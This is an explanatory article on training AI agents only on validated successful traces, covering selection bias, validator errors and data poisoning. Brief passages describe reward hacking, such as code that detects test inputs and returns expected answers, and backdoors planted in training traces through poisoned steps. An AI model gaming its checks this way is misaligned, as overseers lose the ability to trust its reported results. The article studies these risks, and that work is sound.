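# Training AI only on validated successful behaviour: selection bias and data poisoning

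## How records of AI behaviour become training data

Large language models learn to write programs, use tools and carry out long tasks partly from records of earlier attempts at similar work. A developer has a model try many tasks, checks each result, and trains a model on the records of the attempts that passed. This is usually called rejection sampling fine-tuning. Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, call it a standard method for training agents, which are models that act through tools over many steps instead of answering once. The method suits any work in which checking a result takes less effort than producing one. Programming is the clearest case, because a computer can run the check.

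Training only on validated successes assumes that a record that passed its check is worth copying. There are statistical reasons to doubt this, since the attempts that pass may differ from the rest in more than correctness, and security reasons, since someone may have tampered with a record that passes.

### One task, eight attempts

Suppose an open-source library exports tables to spreadsheet files, and a user reports that the last row goes missing whenever a table contains an empty cell. The maintainers fix the bug and add tests so that it does not return. A developer of AI models can turn this episode into a training task. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe the usual recipe, which combines the code from before the fix, the user's complaint (the "issue") and the tests that came with the fix. The model sees the code and the issue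 but not the tests. Some of the tests fail on the old code and must pass on the new code. Others already passed and must still pass, which guards against a fix that breaks something else.

A model now attempts the task eight times. The attempts differ because a language model chooses its words partly at random. Each attempt leaves a *trace* (also called a trajectory or rollout), a step-by-step record of the model's inputs, reasoning and actions. The model reads some files, runs a command, checks the output, edits a line, and finally submits a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. According to *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, the JetBrains Research blog post that accompanies the paper by Slinko and colleagues, an average trace in complex coding work has dozens of steps.

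The hidden tests then run on all eight patches. In this example, the patches from attempts two, five and seven pass and the other five fail, so the model's *pass rate* on the task is three in eight. The tests are the *validator*, which is whatever decides whether a trace succeeded. A *success filter* keeps the traces the validator accepts and drops the others, leaving three here. The developer trains a second model on those three traces. The model that produced the traces is the *teacher*, the model that learns from them is the *student*, and the process is called distillation.

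The same model can be both teacher and student. In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model, attempted each task ten times and was then trained on the 6,548 traces whose patches passed. Its success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, rose from about 11% to about 20%. *SWE-smith* (2025) instead uses strong commercial models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet as teachers and smaller Qwen models as students. Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026) worked at a larger scale in *Marathoner*, mining 100,000 substantial code changes from 10,000 public repositories to build their tasks. Their teacher, Kimi K3, often needed hours to solve one task. They ran Kimi K3 inside three different agent programs so that the student would not come to depend on any one of them, and kept a trace only if every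 test passed.

Tests are only one kind of validator. *Fisher-R1* (2026), a project that trains agents to carry out statistical tests, used an answer key. Its filter kept 3,851 of 4,611 teacher traces, mainly by checking whether each trace reached the right verdict on the hypothesis and whether any p-value it reported (the usual measure of statistical surprise) was within a factor of ten of the correct one. A person or another model can also act as the validator. In the version Lambert (2025) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a "reward model" trained on human preferences scores every answer, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring answers rather than all those above a pass mark.

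Most of these validators check only the final result. JetBrains Research examined one successful coding trace step by step and found that the model had opened a file unrelated to the bug and had started the fix before reproducing the bug, despite instructions to reproduce it first. The final patch was correct, so the tests passed, and an ordinary success filter would keep the whole trace, including both missteps.

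### What happens to the five rejected traces

*Supervised fine-tuning* trains the student to reproduce the three kept traces. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given everything that came before. At every token the teacher wrote in a kept trace, training adjusts the student to make that token a little more probable. Formally, it minimises the sum of −log p(token | everything before it) over all the teacher's tokens. The issue and the computer's replies remain as context, but the student does not learn to produce them. The test results are not part of the sum. The five rejected traces are removed before training, so the student learns nothing from them, including that they were bad. Slinko and colleagues note that 61% of the roughly 25,000 traces in the SWE-smith collection had failed, and that the standard recipe threw them away.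 Every step within a kept trace counts as an equally good example unless the developer makes an exception. The project that trained Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on its own successes, for example, excluded the steps that had set off formatting errors.

*Reinforcement learning* uses the same tests but puts all eight traces to work. In a common variant, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), each trace receives a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. The algorithm then converts the reward into an "advantage", which Lambert defines as

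advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

With three passes in eight attempts, the average reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each accepted trace has an advantage of roughly +1.29 and each rejected trace has one of roughly −0.77. Training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the three traces with a positive advantage and less likely to repeat what it did in the five with a negative one. If all eight attempts had passed, or all had failed, every advantage would be zero and the task would contribute nothing to training.

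The two methods also usually differ in when the attempts are collected. *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compared them on the same problems with the same validator. The fine-tuned model learned from one batch of attempts, all drawn from the model before training, while GRPO drew fresh attempts from the current model at each of its 300 steps. Developers can also combine the two methods. The *Marathoner* student was fine-tuned on successful traces and then trained with GRPO.

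### How a validator errs

A validator can reject a correct result (a *false negative*) or accept a wrong one (a *false positive*). Zhang, Xu and colleagues give examples of both from SWE-Gym, a widely used collection of coding tasks.

The researchers' example of a false negative comes from moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services so that programmers can test code without using them. The issue describes a bug in which moto raises no error when someone removes a permission that does not exist, although the real service does. A sensible patch raises the same error as Amazon, but the hidden test also requires the exact wording of the error message, which the issue does not include. A patch that raises the right error with different wording therefore fails. A small open model passed this test in none of eight attempts. After the researchers added a sentence with the required message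 to the issue, the model passed in seven of eight.

The false positive comes from pandas, a data analysis library. One patch passed every hidden test but ignored an option, `into`, that had worked in the old code. The researchers exposed the fault with a short script that produces the same output on the old code and the maintainers' repair, but a different output on the patch. Five of the six distinct patches that passed the tests for this task were wrong. Across the tasks they checked for this error, about a quarter of all passing patches were wrong.

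Under a success filter, a false positive adds a bad example to the student's training data, while a false negative excludes a good one. A model can also come to produce false positives systematically through *reward hacking*, which means satisfying the validator without doing the task. For example, it might write code that recognises the inputs a test is likely to use and returns the expected answers only for those.

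### Selection, poisoning and origin

*Selection bias* is a systematic difference between the examples kept and the population they came from. For example, if a gym asks its members in November whether they enjoy exercise, the answers may all be honest but will skew positive, because those who hated it left in February.

Keeping only successful attempts can skew a training set even when the validator makes no mistakes. In Chaudhry's experiment, each problem had a single whole number as its answer, so a program could check it exactly. The model made 192 attempts at each of 100 problems, 34 of which were hard, meaning that it had solved them at most once in eight earlier tries. After filtering and the removal of duplicates, 7,961 attempts remained, of which only 595, about 7%, were for hard problems. Five problems dropped out because they had no correct attempts. Ranking by score can have the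 same effect. In a worked example of Lambert's with five questions and four answers to each, taking the five best answers overall yields two for one question and none for another. Whether such an imbalance harms the model trained on the data has to be tested separately.

Chance and difficulty produce selection bias without anyone intending it, whereas in *data poisoning* an adversary deliberately places data in a training set to change what the trained model does. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists poisoning among the attacks on generative AI, both as a way to make a system useless and as a way to make it misbehave. Poisoning can plant a *backdoor*, which is harmful behaviour that appears only when a particular cue, the *trigger*, is present. Because the model behaves normally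 without the trigger, ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the backdoor. Researchers measure such attacks by their *attack success rate*, the share of triggered trials in which the model performs the behaviour the attacker chose.

An adversary could introduce poisoned data at several points, because many parties contribute to a trace. The code and issues come from public repositories, where anyone may have written them. The teacher model may belong to another company, and the traces may come from a third party. Slinko and colleagues, for example, trained their student on traces that the SWE-smith project had generated and released. *Provenance* is the documented origin of data. For a trace, it would cover the model that produced it, the repository and tools the model worked with, the validator that passed it, and every change since. Governments have begun to ask for such records. CISA's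 *AI Data Security*, guidance that the US cybersecurity agency issued in 2025 with the National Security Agency, the FBI and foreign partners, treats data security as a condition of trusting an AI system's output. It proposes practices including digital signatures and provenance tracking, according to a summary by the law firm Willkie (2025).

### Three faults in a kept trace

The spreadsheet example can go wrong in ways that are easy to confuse. In one, the patch from attempt five restores the last row but writes a zero into every empty cell. The hidden tests check only the number of rows, so the patch passes. This trace is a failure that a better validator would have caught.

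Suppose that all three accepted patches are right, but that in each of those attempts the model happened to open the faulty file first. In the five failed attempts, it started in the wrong place and never recovered. The kept traces are correct and honest but unrepresentative. They contain no example of recovering from a bad start, and a model trained on them might learn that bugs are in the first file it opens. Better tests would not help, because the existing tests already classified every patch correctly. Reading any single trace closely would not help either, because the bias is in the collection as a whole and shows only when the kept traces are compared with those the filter dropped.

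Finally, suppose an outsider could alter the traces before they are used for training. Attempt seven still ends in a sound patch, and the tests still pass, but the trace now also shows the model doing something unrelated to the repair, which the outsider wants the student to learn. The validator had no reason to look for this behaviour. The behaviour alone may not show that the trace was poisoned, because a careless teacher could have done the same thing by accident. It is poison because someone added it on purpose, and the evidence for that is in the trace's history. Vassilev and colleagues make the same distinction by excluding from their taxonomy design flaws that cause failures without an adversary.

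A single trace can have more than one of these faults, and people who disagree about success filters tend to have different ones in mind. Some hold that a trace accepted by a sound validator shows the task done properly, so a student should imitate such traces and not failures. Others hold that accepted traces are a biased sample of how work actually goes, so a student trained only on them gets a distorted picture of the task and of its own mistakes. A third view is that developers must judge training data by its origin as well as its result, because they cannot tell from a correct outcome who shaped a trace or why.

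## The case for training only on successes

A failed trace usually contains many good steps. In the spreadsheet example, an attempt might find the right file, reproduce the bug and then get one line of the fix wrong. Supervised fine-tuning on that trace would make every step more likely, including the wrong line. To use the trace safely, a developer would have to separate the good steps from the bad ones, and the tests do not help because they only pass or fail the attempt as a whole.

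Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian (2025), in *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, give this as their reason for storing only successful traces. Their agent kept its successes in a database and looked up relevant ones to use as examples in its prompt, without any retraining. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a simulated home, its success rate rose from 73% to 89%. The original agent needed two or three tries per task to match that.

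Success is also easy to check, and a pass is evidence that both the task and the trace are sound. In *Marathoner*, Zhang and colleagues point out that if a strong model can solve an automatically generated task, the task is probably not broken. This is useful to a developer who has 100,000 such tasks and cannot read them all.

Training only on successes may also be more stable. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) describe reinforcement learning with a reward of +1 for a pass and −1 for a failure as fine-tuning on the accepted traces and unlearning the rejected ones. They suspect that unlearning is less stable than fine-tuning when the only evidence against a trace is its wrong final answer. This has some mathematical support. A good trace's probability cannot rise above one, but the logarithm of a bad trace's probability can fall without limit, and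 lowering it does not indicate what the model should do instead. In their tests on mathematics problems, an improved form of success-only training scored 56.1%, just behind GRPO at 56.3%.

*Human-in-the-loop Online Rejection Sampling for Robotic Manipulation* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) makes the same case for robots. Reinforcement learning for robots often trains a second network to estimate how good each possible movement is, and the robot then drifts towards movements that this network overrates. The paper's method drops the second network and has a person mark each attempt as a success or a failure, and the robot imitates the successes. An operator can take over when the robot is about to fail, but that attempt counts only if it then succeeds. After an hour and a half of training on real hardware, a robot arm picked up a thin moisturiser container and inserted it into its base in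 80% of trials. Across three tasks the method beat plain imitation of human demonstrations by 23.3% on average, although each measurement used only ten trials.

### From robot control to DeepSeek-R1

Learning by imitating better attempts is older than large language models. Sarukkai and colleagues compare their filter to reward-weighted regression, which Peters and Schaal published in 2007 as a way to train robot controllers. The controller imitates its own past actions, giving more weight to those that earned more reward. Anthony and colleagues (2017) trained a network to play the board game Hex by imitating moves chosen by a slower search program. The Decision Transformer of 2021 was trained on poor attempts too, but every attempt was labelled with its score, and the model was then prompted for actions that go with a high score.

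STaR, which Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2022, brought the idea to reasoning in language models. The model writes out its reasoning for each problem and is then trained on the reasoning that led to correct answers. Xiong and colleagues list three ways STaR differs from what developers now call rejection sampling fine-tuning. First, STaR generates only one answer per problem and picks the most probable word at each step. Second, each round of training restarts from the original model. Third, when the model can't solve a problem, STaR puts the correct answer in the prompt and asks for reasoning that leads to it.

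In 2023, Yuan and colleagues used rejection sampling fine-tuning, which samples many answers per problem. ReST (Gulcehre and colleagues, 2023) raises the score an example must reach from one round of fine-tuning to the next, so later rounds use fewer but better examples. The training of DeepSeek-R1 (2025), a reasoning model, included a stage of rejection sampling between two stages of reinforcement learning. By then, filtering served less as an alternative to reinforcement learning than as a step in the same training process.

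### The algorithm and its target

The procedure from the spreadsheet example (sample, validate, filter, fine-tune) can run once or in a loop, where each newly trained model produces the next batch of traces. Xiong and colleagues, for example, used four answers to each of 1,024 problems per round.

Let π(y) be the probability that the model produces trace y on a given task, and let p be its pass rate on that task. Among the accepted traces, y has frequency π(y)/p. A student that fitted these traces perfectly would produce each accepted trace 1/p times as often as before and would never produce a rejected one. With a pass rate of three in eight, each accepted trace becomes 8/3 times as likely. The relative frequencies of the accepted traces don't change, so a model that trains on its own traces is learning a distribution made up entirely of solutions it could already produce. Russo (2026),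 in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, summarizes the rule as "learn to act as you would have, given that you eventually succeed".

That is the ideal case. In practice, the student sees a limited number of traces on a limited set of tasks, and has to do well on other tasks.

An agent also faces outcomes that it does not fully control. Suppose it needs a file that two servers offer. When it picks the reliable server it completes the task 90% of the time, and when it picks the other, 30%. It starts by choosing between them at random, which gives an overall success rate of 60%. Three quarters of its successes will involve the reliable server, simply because that server succeeds three times as often. If the agent now imitates its successes, it will pick the reliable server 75% of the time and succeed 75% of the time. After another round the figures are 90% and 84%. Each round multiplies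 the odds of one action against another by the ratio of their chances of success:

new odds = old odds × (success rate after the first action / success rate after the second)

The rule is an application of Bayes' theorem. Russo uses it to prove that imitating one's successes exactly can never lower the success rate. He also shows that, at a single decision, the relative improvement equals the squared ratio of the standard deviation of success rates across actions to their mean. Here the standard deviation is 30 percentage points and the mean is 60%, so the relative improvement is (30/60)², or 25%, which raises the success rate from 60% to 75%.

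The same formula shows that the method learns slowly when actions have similar success rates. In Russo's example, one action succeeds 49.5% of the time and the other 50.5%. A round of training lifts the overall rate from 50% to 50.005%, and the agent would need about 230 rounds before it chose the better action 99% of the time. With plenty of data, the better action could be identified at once, but the method barely uses that information. Defenders can fairly reply that this is a good way to fail, because the model hardly changes and a developer can see this by comparing it with its predecessor, without running any new attempts.

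### What a training step improves

Fine-tuning proceeds in small steps, each along a gradient, the direction of change in the model's parameters that raises some quantity fastest. When a model trains on its own fresh traces, the first of these steps has a simple meaning. The pass rate p is the sum of π(y) over all acceptable traces, and the gradient of any π(y) equals π(y) times the gradient of its logarithm. Therefore

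∇p = Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) = p × (average of ∇log π(y) over accepted traces)

Dividing both sides by p shows that the average step over one task's accepted traces is ∇p/p, which is the gradient of log p.

With many tasks, the effect of a training step depends on how the developer weights them. If every kept trace counts equally, each task contributes traces in proportion to its pass rate. This cancels the division by p, so the step raises the average pass rate. Russo shows that the result is REINFORCE, one of the oldest reinforcement learning algorithms. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) shows that the step instead raises the average of log p if the developer averages within each task first, so that every task counts equally.

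The logarithm gives more weight to hard tasks, because a small gain in the pass rate p raises log p more when p is small. A task with a 5% pass rate gets ten times the weight of one with a 50% pass rate, assuming enough attempts to find a success every time. With eight attempts per task, the harder one often yields no successes and drops out of the training step, and by Davis and Recht's formula its advantage shrinks to about 3.4 times.

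GRPO fits the same scheme with another function of p, close to the arcsine of the square root of p. Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer any of these functions, since a model that always answered correctly would maximise all of them. This is the strongest theoretical support available for the view that successes are enough, because it means that filtered imitation is a form of reinforcement learning and that its goal differs from GRPO's mainly in how it weights the tasks.

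The equivalence holds only for the first training step on a fresh batch. Later steps on the same traces move the student towards the successful behaviour of the model that produced them, from which the student has already begun to diverge. The equivalence also does not cover distillation, where the student moves towards the teacher's successful behaviour and the case for training depends on the teacher being better than the student.

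### Three recipes from 2026

Zhang and colleagues had Kimi K3, the *Marathoner* teacher, attempt the same 53,000 coding tasks in each of three agent programs. Of these tasks, 3,000 chained five smaller tasks into one. The filter kept 14,159 traces from Claude Code, 13,583 from Codex and 13,078 from OpenClaw, or 40,820 in all. That is about one trace for every four tasks in each program.

The student was Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. Fine-tuning on these traces raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 43.8% to 58.4%, and on Terminal Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, from 27.3% to 49.7%. It still scored low on very long tasks, rising from 0 to 2.9% on SWE-Marathon. Reinforcement learning then raised the three scores to 77.5%, 57.2% and 8.2%. The gains from fine-tuning are large, but they reflect the combined effect of the teacher, the tasks and the filter, so they do not show how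 much the filter added.

In *EvoCUA*, Xue, Peng and colleagues (2026) train agents to operate a desktop computer by looking at the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. The researchers generate each task together with a program that checks the result. They increase the number of attempts at each task in stages and stop once the pass rate clears a threshold, which falls as the number of attempts grows. Easy tasks therefore finish early, and most of the computing goes to tasks that the agent solves only some of the time.

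After a trace passes the check, a second model looks for redundant steps and masks them so that the student does not learn to reproduce them. Xue and colleagues found that without such strict filtering the agent became fragile, for instance clicking the same spot repeatedly. Some of the tasks are impossible, and the correct result is to say so and stop. For these, the filter removes all the intermediate actions and keeps only the reasoning and the decision to give up. An agent trained only on completed tasks would have no examples of this decision, so the recipe counts the right outcome as a success even when the user doesn't get what they asked for.

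Xue and colleagues report that this stage raised one model's score on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, by 3.13 percentage points and another's by 3.69. In a separate experiment, they ran three rounds of this stage alone. The gain over the starting model was 2.61 points with 20,000 samples, 6.79 with 226,000 and 8.12 with a million. Using fifty times as much data roughly tripled the gain, which suggests that training a model on more of its own successes has diminishing returns.

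*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), from a Tencent team, describes a model meant to guide robots and a training recipe designed to filter out lucky guesses. Many of the training questions have short answers, which a model can get right without sound reasoning. The team first used reinforcement learning to produce a model that reasons well, then had that model answer each question four times. They kept a reasoning trace only if it reached the right answer and another model judged it coherent and consistent with the image. The filter also favoured questions on which the samples agreed. Agreement helps because a blind guess on a four-option question is right a quarter of the time, but four blind guesses are all correct only once in 256.

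About a million examples remained after filtering. The team used them to retrain an earlier version of the model, from before its reinforcement learning, because training the later version further would have carried over its narrow habits. The finished model averages 8.4 points more than its predecessor across 38 benchmarks, but that gain reflects every change to data, design and training. One drawback of the agreement rule is that it favours easy questions, because four samples agree on the right answer most often where the model already does well. The EvoCUA recipe instead makes its extra attempts on difficult questions.

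### What the view assumes

All of this depends on the validator being correct. Russo's guarantee applies to whatever the validator measures, and if that differs from the real goal, training can make the model worse. He illustrates this with 100 simulated slot machines, one of which reliably pays well while the rest pay less on average but vary widely. Counting only high payouts as successes helps at first, because the reliable machine exceeds the threshold most often. At a still higher threshold, the successes come mainly from lucky pulls on the volatile machines, so the average payout falls.

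In Lu and colleagues' robot experiments, success on the moisturiser task fell from 80% to 60% when a trained classifier replaced the human judge. They blame failures that the classifier accepted, but with ten trials per figure, the difference is only two attempts. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) had Claude examine the reasoning behind one model's correct mathematics answers. Claude judged the reasoning flawed in 26% of them, all of which would have been accepted by a check against an answer key.

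The view also assumes that hard tasks get enough attempts. A model that solves a task 2% of the time has only a 15% chance of producing a success in eight tries, and needs about 150 tries for a 95% chance. If it never succeeds, it has no successes to learn from. Davis and Recht stress that refining the algorithm cannot solve this problem, because either the model or the engineer has to supply a correct answer. In the robot experiments, the operator supplied corrections, and without them the success rate on the moisturiser task was zero.

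Finally, the view assumes that the traces are accurate records of what a model did. This matters because, under the odds rule, filtering doesn't change the odds of an action that has no effect on the outcome. Its success rate matches that of the alternatives, so the ratio is one. Suppose a teacher opens an irrelevant file in a fifth of its attempts, whether or not they succeed. It will do so in a fifth of the kept traces too, and a student that copies them well will open the file at the same rate. The filter also keeps traces in which someone else has inserted a step, provided the task still passes.

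## The case that successes are a biased sample

A validator that never errs guarantees that every kept trace succeeded, but the kept traces can still give a misleading picture of the work. They are a sample chosen by outcome, and economists worked out long ago how such samples mislead. Their standard example is women's wages. A researcher can observe a wage only for a woman who works, and she is more likely to work if she can earn a good one. Heckman (1979), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, treated the resulting bias as equivalent to leaving a variable out of the analysis. In simplified form:

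average outcome in the selected sample = predicted outcome + average effect of unmeasured factors in that sample

The last term is zero in a random sample, but in a selected sample it depends on whatever affected selection. For example, having children may influence whether a woman works, so it can appear to influence her wage even if employers ignore it.

The usual correction estimates how likely each person was to enter the sample, which requires some information about the people who are missing. Researchers can make this estimate if they know the ages and families of women without jobs, but not if their data cover only workers. A developer who leaves failed traces out of training still has the information for such a correction, as long as they store the traces rather than delete them.

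Some gaps are harder to correct. A lender finds out whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls testing a lending model against loan officers' decisions. Repayment records showed who was right when the model would have refused a loan the officers granted, but there were no records to check when it would have granted one they refused. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this the selective labels problem and illustrated it with bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would return only if the judge releases them. Standard corrections for selection often fail here, according to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*. If officers never lend to a certain kind of applicant, reweighting the other applicants can't reveal whether that kind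 would have repaid. Tasks that a teacher never solves leave the same kind of gap in a set of successful traces.

Keeping only successful examples can distort which tasks a student sees, how risky its methods are, how varied its solutions are and how well it copes with its own mistakes.

### Easy tasks dominate

Suppose a teacher attempts each of 1,000 tasks eight times, succeeding on 90% of its attempts at the easier half and 10% of its attempts at the harder half. Keeping only the successes leaves about 500 × 8 × 0.9 = 3,600 traces from the easier tasks and 500 × 8 × 0.1 = 400 from the harder ones, so 90% of the training set comes from the easier tasks.

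The developer could instead keep one trace per solved task. That leaves about 500 easy traces, because eight failures in a row on an easy task almost never happen, and about 285 hard ones, because the chance of at least one success in eight attempts is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. The share of hard traces rises from 10% to 36%, but both rules still exclude the other 215 or so hard tasks, which have no successful trace.

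*DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports this bias toward easier problems in MetaMathQA, a popular set of mathematics solutions generated with GPT-3.5. The hardest of five difficulty levels had the most problems in the original collection, but after filtering it supplied only 10.5% of the solutions, and 51.1% of its problems had none. The bias was milder on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, most of which the models could solve.

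Agents show the same pattern. In *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026), a teacher made four passes over the SWE-Gym coding tasks and solved 34.3% of them at least once, leaving about two thirds without a successful trace. *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning* (Lan, Bai and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 as a teacher on WebShop, a simulated online shop, where GPT-4 solved about 35% of the training tasks. A student that went on to train on its own successes still left roughly half of the remaining tasks unsolved.

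It is less clear how much the imbalance harms the student. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan et al., 2024) limited each task to two traces. The student did slightly better and trained faster than when every success was included. But a cap that was too low made the student worse because it removed too much data.

The usual response is to make more attempts at hard tasks. Tong and colleagues tried two versions. The first samples until every problem has 40 correct solutions, which in the worked example would take about 44 attempts on an easy task and 400 on a hard one. The second sets the number of solutions in proportion to how often the model fails, up to 192 for the hardest problems, and keeps at least one for each easy problem so that the student doesn't lose the ability to solve those. A limit on attempts stops the search from running forever. With about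 590,000 examples in each training set, both versions beat ordinary filtering on average across six mathematics benchmarks. The teacher model had only 7 billion parameters, but with more than 100 attempts per problem it solved over 90% of a sample of 500 problems at least once.

To divide attempts among problems by difficulty, a developer needs to know how hard each problem is. Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL*, estimate this from a trial batch and then give more attempts to problems with lower pass rates. Xiong, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforce-Ada*, object that a small trial batch often contains no successes on a hard problem. The estimated pass rate is then zero, and the method drops a problem that needed more attempts. One version of their own method, designed for reinforcement learning,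 keeps sampling until it has enough correct answers. They report that it reached the same performance up to twice as fast as GRPO for the same total number of attempts. They also found that a small mathematics model solved 26.5% of problems on a single attempt but 81.3% at least once in 256 attempts, so many problems that seemed impossible could be solved, though rarely. However, more attempts also give lucky guesses more chances to pass.

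Many developers deliberately remove the hardest tasks. *SWE-Master* (2026) excludes coding issues that the teacher always or never solved. *Vela* (2026) has a model answer each task four times and keeps only tasks with an average score between 0.2 and 0.8. With pass/fail scoring, this rule would discard about two thirds of each half of the worked example. It corrects the excess of easy tasks but worsens the shortage of hard ones. Developers have practical reasons to remove hard tasks, since attempts at them are expensive and some never-solved tasks are mislabelled.

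For tasks that even strong models never solve, *SWE-Bench++* (2025) proposes adding hints to the model's instructions: function signatures and a map of dependencies, which a program extracts from the real fix. With these hints, the pass rate rises from zero to about 70%. However, the resulting traces differ from unaided successes because the model knew roughly where to look. A student model that imitates them without the hints may learn to go straight to a file it has no reason to choose.

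### Hidden risk

Suppose an agent has two ways to tidy a database. A shortcut works in 95% of runs and destroys data in the other 5%. A careful method works in 90% of runs and otherwise stops with an error message, leaving the database unchanged. The validator keeps only successful runs. If 1,000 runs are split evenly between the methods, it keeps 475 runs of the shortcut and 450 of the careful method. None of these 925 runs shows any damage, because the validator discarded the 25 that destroyed data, along with 50 harmless failures.

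Under Russo's odds rule, each round of training multiplies the odds of the shortcut by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.056. After 20 rounds, the shortcut's share grows from 50% to about 75%. The overall success rate rises from 92.5% to 93.7%, so a benchmark that counts passes would show an improvement, but the share of runs that destroy data also rises, from 2.5% to 3.7%.

The problem comes from treating all failures alike. If a success scores 1, a harmless failure 0 and destroyed data −c, the careful method averages 0.90 and the shortcut averages 0.95 − 0.05c. The careful method is therefore better whenever c is more than 1, meaning that losing the data does more harm than one success does good. A success filter in effect sets c to zero. Reinforcement learning with the same pass-or-fail reward would also favour the shortcut, so putting the failures back does not solve the problem by itself. But a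 developer who uses reinforcement learning can add a penalty for destroyed data, whereas a success filter removes the runs to which the penalty would apply.

Krakovsky (2004) describes a similar argument about business by Jerker Denrell, who studies organisations. Firms that take big risks tend to do very well or very badly, while cautious firms end up in the middle. Anyone who studies only the top firms will therefore find that risk goes with success. The firms that took the same risks and lost have closed or changed course, and left few records. Denrell had the idea at a seminar on people who had founded several companies. The speaker praised their persistence and their ability to win support for ideas that others doubted, and Denrell thought people needed the same qualities to fail spectacularly.

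A related problem arises when a student copies runs that succeeded by luck. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, studied this in methods such as the Decision Transformer, which imitate runs with a chosen score. In their simplest example, an agent chooses among three actions equally often. The first always gives a reward of 1. The second is a gamble that gives 1 half the time but averages −2.5 because of its large losses. The third never gives exactly 1. Among the runs that scored 1, two thirds took the first action and one third won the gamble. An agent that copies those runs therefore gambles a third of the time and averages 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5), or about −0.17, although the first action would give it 1 every time. More data doesn't help, because the proportions stay the same.

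This is consistent with Russo's guarantee, which covers the chance of earning 1 but not how much the agent loses the rest of the time. Copying raises that chance from 50% to 83%, as guaranteed. Further rounds with fresh data would fix this example, since the sure payment succeeds twice as often as the gamble and would soon replace it. However, they make the database example worse, because there the dangerous method succeeds more often.

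Paster and colleagues address this by grouping runs according to what the agent chose to do and giving every run its group's average score, so a bad bet that happens to win still gets a low score. A neural network forms the groups. Training penalises it if a run's group helps to predict how the environment will respond, since that would mean luck had affected the grouping. The method scored 0.81 out of a possible 1 on the tile-merging game 2048, compared with 0.57 for the Decision Transformer. At Connect Four against an opponent that moved partly at random, the scores were 0.99 and 0.80.

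On a pass-or-fail score, the shortcut averages 0.95 and the careful method 0.90, so comparing averages would still favour the shortcut, even though it can destroy data. The developer also has to score destroyed data lower than an ordinary failure. It would be simpler to reject any trace that uses the shortcut, but that works only if someone already knows the shortcut is dangerous, and they would learn that from the discarded runs.

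### Common solutions crowd out rare ones

In the ideal case, a solution that makes up 2% of the correct traces for a task still makes up 2% after training. Real training differs in two ways. First, samples are finite. A solution with a 2% share has a 36% chance of being absent from a batch of 50 kept traces. A student model that isn't trained on it may stop producing it, and then it cannot appear in the next batch either. Second, one model handles many tasks, so habits that work on most of them can displace habits that only a few tasks need.

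*Distributional Biases in Post-Training* (Bu, Huang et al., 2025) analyses the second effect mathematically. It represents reasoning as a path through layers of statements, in which some steps are likely and others unlikely. For example, a language model could decide whether 3.9 is greater than 3.11 by comparing digits from left to right or by doing the arithmetic. Comparing digits is the common path and works here, but deciding whether 0.8 + 3.1 is greater than 2.11 + 1.0 needs the rarer path. Averaged over all questions of this type, the common path is right more often, so each training step favours it. The paper proves that, in its mathematical model, enough training drives the probability of every rare path towards zero, so questions that only a rare path can answer become unsolvable. The proof covers rejection sampling fine-tuning and three forms of reinforcement learning, including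 GRPO, as long as nothing keeps the language model near its starting point.

Bu and colleagues then simulated a small version, with four layers of two statements each. The table shows the percentage of each kind of generated path on the training task.

| Training method | Common valid path | Rare valid path | Invalid path |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7 | 8.1 | 70.3 |
| Rejection sampling fine-tuning | 95.2 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
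| REINFORCE | 94.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Reinforcement learning that rejects easy questions | 49.6 | 17.4 | 33.0 |
| GRPO with a penalty for leaving the starting model | 46.5 | 16.3 | 37.3 |

Rejection sampling fine-tuning made the model far more accurate and cut the rare paths from 27% of valid paths to about 2%. On a second task that shared some of the same statements, valid paths fell from 21% to 3%. The REINFORCE row may be the better guide to what developers do, because the usual recipe for rejection sampling fixes the kept traces before training, and its first step on fresh traces then matches REINFORCE. Bu and colleagues' formula for rejection sampling lets the training step also change which traces are sampled.

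Both remedies in the table kept more of the rare paths, but after the same amount of training about a third of their paths were still invalid. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) uses a version of the first remedy in practice, permanently removing a coding task from the training pool once all eight attempts in a group solve it. The second remedy, KL regularisation, adds a penalty that grows as the model's probabilities move away from their starting values.

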